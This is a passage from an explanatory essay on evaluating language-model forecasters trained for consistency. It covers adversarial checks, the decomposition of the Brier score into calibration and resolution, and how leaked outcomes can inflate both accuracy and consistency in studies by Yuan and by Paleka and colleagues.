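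The proposed adversary, a second model that looks for checks the forecaster will fail, could catch a forecaster that relies on the word "not" by writing negations without it, such as pairing "Will the price reach $100?" with "Will the price stay below $100?" But rewarding the adversary for violations could also train it to write flawed questions that even correct forecasts would fail, like the Mars question that left out a landing without a spacewalk. A separate verifier would have to reject those questions. Even a perfect adversary couldn't find a contradiction in forecasts that consistently describe an invented world, because they contain none.

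Held-out checks are useful for showing whether a model has learned only the relations it trained on. For example, they showed that ArbitrageForecaster's negation repair doubled violations on the conditional check. But they are a poor measure of accuracy. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on outcomes became worse at negation while its forecasts on other questions improved. Held-out checks also become less useful if developers repeatedly use them to choose between models.

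Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, and we can detect this only by comparing them with outcomes. If a model is trained on both outcomes and consistency, the true probabilities minimise both the expected Brier score and the consistency penalty, because they are themselves consistent. Adding the penalty therefore doesn't change which forecasts are best, whereas adding a confidence term would.

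This protection covers only questions with outcomes. In the loss that Yuan and colleagues used, those are the original questions. If a model correctly gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning, it could also give 60% to a win by at least 5 points, and neither the outcomes nor the consistency penalty would correct it. Only the proximity term discourages this. Questions about the distant future are harder still, because a model could become accurate about the next few months while its forecasts for 2040 remained consistent but without any basis.

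### How to tell better forecasts from better form

A fair test should score only the original questions. If it included the generated ones, the score could improve through projection alone, without the model learning anything.

The test should also compare the trained model with projection, which needs no training, and with an average of repeated forecasts that uses the same amount of computation. The comparison by Yuan and colleagues comes close to this. Their method used an average of 7.2 forecasts per original question, while the simple average used ten. If the random errors in each run are independent, averaging k runs removes a share 1 − 1/k of the error they cause, which is 90% for ten runs and 86% for 7.2. The simple average would therefore have improved the Brier score by about 6.3% with equal numbers of forecasts, instead of 6.6%, so the extra runs made little difference. (This leaves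 out the cost of the second model.)

It also helps to split the Brier score into parts. Group the questions by forecast, and let nₖ be the number of questions that received the forecast fₖ, oₖ the share of those that resolved yes, N the total number of questions, and ō the overall share that resolved yes. Then

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is the calibration error, here with the gaps squared. The second, called resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. The name is unrelated to how a question resolves. The last term depends only on the questions.

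An example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows why the difference matters. Forecasters give each of 100 eligible cardinals a probability of becoming pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The table adds a third forecaster, which gives every cardinal 3%.

| Forecasts | Sum of probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
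|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% for everyone | 300% | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0103 |
| 1% for everyone | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 10% for five favourites, 0.5% for the rest | 97.5% | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0085 |

Changing 3% to 1% makes the forecasts consistent and improves the Brier score, but the forecaster still can't tell who is more likely to win. The forecaster with favourites has the best Brier score, even though it is the worst calibrated and its probabilities don't quite add up to 100%.

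If consistency training reduced only the calibration error, the model would have learned to use the probability scale better, which is useful but limited. Higher resolution would mean that it had become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The comparison with averaging would still matter, because reducing random noise can also raise resolution. Yuan and colleagues report only the total Brier score, so it isn't clear which part improved. Splitting the score also needs plenty of data, and with 243 market questions in ten groups, each group would have only about 24 questions, so chance would affect both parts.

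The mix of questions can also hide real improvements. Paleka and colleagues consider a test where half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the others gets a Brier score of 0.125. One that lowers its score on the 50% events from 0.25 to 0.15 but learns nothing about the rare ones gets a better score, about 0.10. They recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

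They also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date. A model that gambles on one election can get lucky once but is unlikely to do so every time. The 2026 test by Yuan and colleagues covered a single eight-week period.

### Leaked outcomes can look like consistency

Leaks are a particular problem for this research because they improve accuracy and consistency together. If leaked information reveals that an event happened, a forecaster can give the event nearly 100% and its negation nearly 0%. A researcher might then conclude that the two improvements are connected, when both came from the leak.

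*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, published by Paleka and colleagues at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes several ways later information can leak into a forecasting test. A search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October. Stated training cutoffs can also be unreliable. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023, but when the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting. The researchers suggest using only questions from after a model's release, or at least from a few months after its stated cutoff.

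Prediction-market prices can leak too, and a model that copies them will look consistent, as noted earlier.

Yuan and colleagues took precautions, but some later information could still have leaked through web search. Their method would magnify any leak, because the second model reads about seven reasoning traces for each original question. If 1% of GPT-5.1's forecasts drew on a page that revealed the outcome, about 7% of clusters would contain such a trace. The second model could then apply the answer to the whole cluster, whereas a simple average of ten runs would dilute it.

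Leaks in about 2% of forecasts could explain the whole accuracy gain if each leak revealed the original outcome and the second model always recognised it. Leaks would also fit the finding that most of the gain disappeared without the traces. There is no evidence that this happened, but researchers could check by searching the traces for information from after the forecast date, or by seeing whether the gain came mostly from very large improvements on a few questions. A live test, with every forecast recorded before its question resolves, would show whether the gain persists without leaks, and one of this size would take only a few months.
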